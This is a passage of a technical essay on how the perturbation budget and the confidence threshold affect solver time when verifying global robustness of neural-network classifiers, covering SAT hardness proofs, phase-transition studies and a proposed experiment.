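If no x satisfies φ, the classifier always outputs 0, so no flip changes its output. If some a satisfies φ, the classifier outputs 1 at (a, 1) and 0 at (a, 0), which are one flip apart. So an input whose output can be changed by one flip exists exactly when φ is satisfiable. A fast method for finding such inputs would also solve every SAT problem quickly, so the task is NP-hard.

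The classifier is easy to build as a logic gate network, because two-input gates can compute φ. Goyal and Dutta show how to do the same with binarised neurons. With +1 for true and −1 for false, a neuron that adds 2 to the sum of three inputs is negative only if all three are false, so its sign computes OR. Subtracting m − 1 from the sum of m inputs and taking the sign gives AND.

The problem is still hard with a confidence threshold. If every output gate of class 1 copies g and every output gate of class 0 copies the negation of g, then one class has all its gates on and the other has none. Every input therefore has confidence 1, so any threshold κ below 1 includes all inputs. The construction also works for the per-feature budget of Kresse and colleagues if each bit of x becomes a two-category feature that must stay fixed and y becomes a one-bit numerical feature.

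This proof applies equally to every budget of 1 or more, because one flip is enough to produce a violation if φ is satisfiable, and no budget produces one if φ is unsatisfiable. It therefore cannot explain why ε = 1 took longer than ε = 5. The proof also concerns only the worst case, and networks trained on census data may be much easier to certify than networks built from hard formulas.

### What happens at a budget of zero

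Solver time cannot keep rising all the way down to ε = 0. At that budget the two inputs are identical, so they get the same label and the property holds for every κ. A short proof always exists. The two copies have equal inputs, so their first-layer gates have equal outputs, and so do the gates in each later layer and the comparators that count the output bits. Each equality takes a few steps, so the length of the proof grows only in proportion to the size of the formula. (The fairness queries of Kresse and colleagues also use ε = 0, but they require the sensitive attribute to differ, so the two inputs are never identical.)

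With flip budgets there is nothing between 0 and 1, so ε = 1 can be the slowest budget even though ε = 0 is trivial. With real-valued budgets, we can calculate where queries become easy. Take a two-class softmax network in which neither score changes by more than K per unit of distance. The weights give such a K quickly, though it may be much larger than necessary. Within a budget ε, one class's lead over the other changes by at most 2Kε, so there is no violating pair if

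2Kε ≤ ln(κ/(1 − κ)).

With K = 100 and κ = 0.9, the right-hand side is about 2.20, so this calculation proves the property without a search for any budget up to about 0.011. At κ = 0.53125, the lowest threshold above 0.5 in the earlier bisection, it proves the property for budgets up to about 0.0006. If a tool runs this check first, every query at a fixed κ above 0.5 becomes easy once ε is small enough.

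### Tighter constraints do not need longer proofs

A clause-learning SAT solver proves that a formula is unsatisfiable by deriving new clauses from existing ones until it reaches a contradiction. At a fixed κ, reducing the budget cannot make the shortest such proof much longer.

Suppose the formula is unsatisfiable at ε = 2. Its budget clauses require that xᵢ₊₂ implies x′ᵢ, and the same with the inputs swapped. At ε = 1, xᵢ₊₂ implies x′ᵢ₊₁, and a well-formed thermometer code guarantees that x′ᵢ₊₁ implies x′ᵢ. Combining these implications gives the ε = 2 clause in one step. The solver could therefore derive every ε = 2 budget clause from the ε = 1 formula and then repeat the ε = 2 proof. For three features of 20 bits each, this adds 108 steps. Reusing a proof from ε = 5 would add 360 steps.

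Solvers do not generally find the shortest proof, so this argument puts no limit on running time. But if two budgets both give UNSAT at the same κ and the smaller one takes much longer, the delay comes from how the solver searched, not from the lack of a short proof. Clauses learned at a larger budget also remain valid at a smaller one for the same κ, so a solver could reuse them. Kresse and colleagues plan to explore this kind of incremental solving.

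For SAT answers, a tighter budget has a different effect, because it leaves the solver fewer violating pairs to find.

### Candidate causes of slow searches at ε = 1

In the eight-level example, the two searches differ in more than their budgets. Each search starts with a SAT answer at κ = 0.5 and then makes four more queries. The second column counts ordered pairs, and the last column counts the pairs within the budget whose first input has confidence above the returned threshold.

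| ε | Violating pairs at κ = 0.5 | Next four answers | Threshold returned | Pairs the final proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 22 | UNSAT, UNSAT, UNSAT, SAT | 0.5625 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 of 34 | UNSAT, SAT, SAT, UNSAT | 0.71875 | 14 |
| 3 | 12 of 44 | SAT, UNSAT, SAT, SAT | 0.875 | 8 |
| 4 | 20 of 52 | SAT, SAT, SAT, UNSAT | 0.96875 | 0 |

These differences suggest four causes of the slow searches at ε = 1. All four are conjectures, because search totals cannot separate them.

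**Violating pairs are rarer under a smaller budget.** In the example, 9% of the permitted pairs violate the property at ε = 1 and 38% at ε = 4. The remark about tighter constraints most naturally refers to this. But rare solutions are not always harder to find. McCreesh, Pettersson and Prosser (2019), in *Understanding the Empirical Hardness of Random Optimisation Problems*, searched random graphs for the largest clique, which is the largest set of points that are all connected to each other. When the largest clique had 20 points, their solver found the only one in a sparse graph somewhat faster than it found one of several in a denser graph. Most of the work was eliminating the rest of the search space, which was larger in the denser graphs.

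**The decisive proofs cover more inputs.** κ* is lower at a small budget, so more inputs have confidence above it. But each of these inputs has fewer neighbours, which reduces the number of pairs to rule out. In the example the first effect is stronger, and the number of pairs falls from 16 to 0 as the budget grows. Nobody has published the corresponding numbers for Adult.

**Bisection can need more UNSAT proofs at a smaller budget.** The example needs three at ε = 1 but only one at ε = 4. Zweig, Palla and Vicsek (2010), in *What makes a phase transition?*, explain why UNSAT answers tend to take longer. A backtracking solver can stop at the first solution, but it has to search the whole tree to show that there is none. If a tree has one solution in a random place, the solver finds it halfway through on average.

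However, the number of proofs can explain only a limited difference in solver time. If every UNSAT query took the same time and every SAT query took less, the search at ε = 1 would take less than three times as long as the search at ε = 4. A single query may also account for much of the total time. On the hardest graphs that McCreesh and colleagues tested, finding the largest clique and proving that no larger one existed took only 2.2 times as much work as the hardest single yes-or-no question. VHAGaR was also usually faster at larger perturbations on digits, even though it does not bisect.

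At large budgets, the confidence threshold κ ends up vacuous, meaning that no input reaches it. The solver can then refute the formula using one copy of the network and the confidence condition, without using the second input. This may often be quick, but it isn't guaranteed to be. Suppose class A has two output gates that are always on, while class B has one gate that computes NOT φ(x) and one that is always off. The confidence is 1 if x satisfies φ and 2/3 otherwise. A threshold of 0.7 is then vacuous exactly when φ is unsatisfiable, so recognising a vacuous threshold can be as hard as any UNSAT proof.

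Vacuous thresholds are also unlikely to be the whole explanation. On the five-class version of Adult, solving was generally slowest at ε = 1, even though some models had non-vacuous thresholds at large budgets.

### Why larger budgets slow down abstraction

TwoSafe, Athavale and colleagues' tool, works with bounds on the difference between the two runs, and these bounds start out wider when ε is larger. Athavale and colleagues expect the wider bounds to make splits more likely. An exact SAT encoding does not have this difficulty. At ε = 0 the difference starts at exactly 0 and stays there.

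The errors added later also grow with the budget. Wang and colleagues use two straight lines to bound the difference at a ReLU. Doubling the range of the incoming difference doubles the error of this bound, and the next layer starts from the wider range.

This can explain why TwoSafe's times on the human activity network jumped from seconds to more than two hours. After one pass through the network, the tool has a bound D on how much one class's lead over another can change. Let g = ln(κ/(1 − κ)). Violating the asymmetric property requires a change of more than g, and violating the symmetric property requires a change of more than 2g. One pass is therefore enough to certify the asymmetric property if D ≤ g, and the symmetric property if D ≤ 2g.

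| Property at ε = 0.01 | κ | Change needed for a violation | TwoSafe's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.8 | 2.77 | timeout |
| Symmetric | 0.9 | 4.39 | proved |
| Asymmetric | 0.9 | 2.20 | timeout |
| Asymmetric | 0.99 | 4.60 | proved |

All four results fit a value of D between 2.77 and 4.39. If D is proportional to ε, it is between 0.28 and 0.44 at ε = 0.001. The asymmetric proof at that budget with κ = 0.6 requires D to be at most 0.41, which also fits. These ranges are inferred from the published answers rather than measured, and TwoSafe uses more information than this one bound. But they are consistent with the fact that no proof on this network needed a split. When a single pass fails, the tool must split, and with 561 inputs it has 1,683 initial generators to choose from.

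In a local query, a larger budget also leaves the signs of more neurons undetermined, but this effect is mostly absent in a global query. VHAGaR's mixed-integer solver gives exact answers but uses linear bounds to reach them, so loose bounds and the causes in the previous section may both affect its speed. That could be why larger perturbations made it faster on digits but sometimes slower on clothing and photographs, although no experiment has separated the two influences.

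### How hard are queries near the boundary?

Studies of other SAT problems have found the hardest cases near the boundary between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), attributed this to a high density of widely separated near-solutions, which trap search algorithms.

The standard test case is random 3-SAT, in which each clause contains three randomly chosen variables, each negated with probability one half. A solution is easy to find when there are few clauses per variable, and contradictions appear quickly when there are many. *Where do hard problems really exist?* (2023) puts the boundary between these two cases at 4.267 clauses per variable, with the hardest formulas near it.

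Zweig and colleagues found that, as they added clauses, proving UNSAT took steadily less work, while finding a solution took the most work near the boundary. This peak disappeared when the solver had to count all solutions instead of stopping at the first. They conclude that the peak comes from stopping early, not from a change in the structure of the formulas. Their UNSAT result agrees with the argument about budgets, since tighter constraints made refutation easier.

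The figure of 4.267 does not apply to verification. *Phase Transition and Network Structure in Realistic SAT Problems* (2013) found that realistic formulas also have a transition, but at significantly different points from random ones. In the encoding of a logic gate network, the number of clauses per variable hardly changes with the budget. The random boundary also describes a change in the proportion of satisfiable formulas among many, whereas a single network has a definite κ* at each budget. McCreesh and colleagues add that problems with more than one kind of constraint can behave in much more complicated ways. A global robustness query has several kinds, involving gates, input codes, distances and counts.

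Planning problems are a closer comparison, because their formulas are structured and have a single boundary between unsatisfiable and satisfiable. Rintanen's *Evaluation Strategies for Planning as Satisfiability* uses formulas that are satisfiable exactly when a plan of a given length exists. It illustrates the typical pattern with solving times of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 1, 5 and 10 seconds for the unsatisfiable lengths 1 to 6, then 0.5 seconds for length 7, the first with a plan. The UNSAT proofs get harder as the constraints loosen towards the boundary, and the first satisfiable formula is often, though not always, much faster to solve. Some of the increase may come from planning formulas getting bigger with each extra step, whereas a robustness formula stays almost the same size as κ changes.

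The fairness queries of Kresse and colleagues fit this pattern, since they slowed down as κ approached the boundary. *Estimating the Hardness of Optimisation* (Thiébaux, Slaney and Kilby, 2000) similarly reports that deciding whether a solution exists within a given bound is typically much easier than finding the optimum, unless the bound is close to the optimum. Bisection keeps the number of queries low but moves towards the slow queries near the boundary. Streeter and Smith (2007), in *Using Decision Procedures Efficiently for Optimization*, therefore choose queries to reduce total time rather than the number of queries.

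If verification follows the same pattern, the budget that takes longest to verify depends on κ. In the eight-level example, the answer at κ = 0.6 changes between ε = 1 and ε = 2, so small budgets should be slowest. At κ = 0.9 it changes between ε = 3 and ε = 4, so larger budgets should be slowest. Two studies that use different values of κ could therefore report opposite trends in solver time as the budget grows, even with the same network and solver.

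This explains why each search is slow, but not why a whole search is slowest at ε = 1, because bisection approaches the boundary at every budget. The difference in search time must come from something that differs between the boundaries, such as how many inputs the decisive proof covers.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The most direct test would replace bisection with a full grid that runs every budget at every threshold on a fixed list. In the eight-level example, the grid would give these answers.

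| κ | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | SAT | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| 0.6 | UNSAT | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| 0.8 | UNSAT | UNSAT | SAT | SAT |
| 0.9 | UNSAT | UNSAT | UNSAT | SAT |
| 0.96 | vacuous | vacuous | vacuous | vacuous |

The row for 0.5 shows how the budget affects the time to find a violation, and the row for 0.9 shows, at three budgets, how it affects the time to prove UNSAT. Averaging over the row for 0.6 would mix the two effects. The analysis should leave out the vacuous cases. Thresholds for a real network should come from its list of possible confidence values, so that no two queries are equivalent.

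Each candidate cause predicts a different result:

- If rare violations are the problem, SAT answers should get faster as ε grows at the same κ.
- If the low κ* is the problem, UNSAT times should depend mainly on κ, and the proofs just above κ* should be slowest at ε = 1.
- If the number of UNSAT proofs is the problem, the hardest single query should take about as long at every budget, and only the search totals should differ.
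- If vacuous thresholds are the reason large budgets look fast, removing them should remove most of the difference.

Adult has few enough inputs to list them all, so an experimenter could also count the violating pairs and covered inputs for every query. These counts would show whether solver time follows the budget itself or one of the quantities that change with it. The experimenter could also run queries at ε = 0 to check that the solver finds the trivial proof.

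The grid would need several networks and several solver seeds, because a SAT solver's time on a single formula can vary by chance. Five networks, six budgets from 0 to 5, ten thresholds and five solver seeds make 1,500 queries. If every query ran to an eight-hour limit, the grid would take 12,000 core-hours, or about five days on a 96-core processor like the one Kresse and colleagues used. Each query should start without clauses learned from earlier ones, and a timeout should count as a minimum solving time, not as a missing value.

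The solver should also record its proofs. If ε = 1 takes longer than ε = 2 at the same κ and both are UNSAT, the experimenter can add the ε = 2 budget clauses to the ε = 1 formula and run it again. These clauses are redundant, so a large speed-up would show that the solver had missed a shorter proof. For ReLU networks, the experimenter should run the same grid with TwoSafe and record the number of splits and the width of the bounds after one pass. This would test directly whether a larger ε slows the tool by loosening the bounds.
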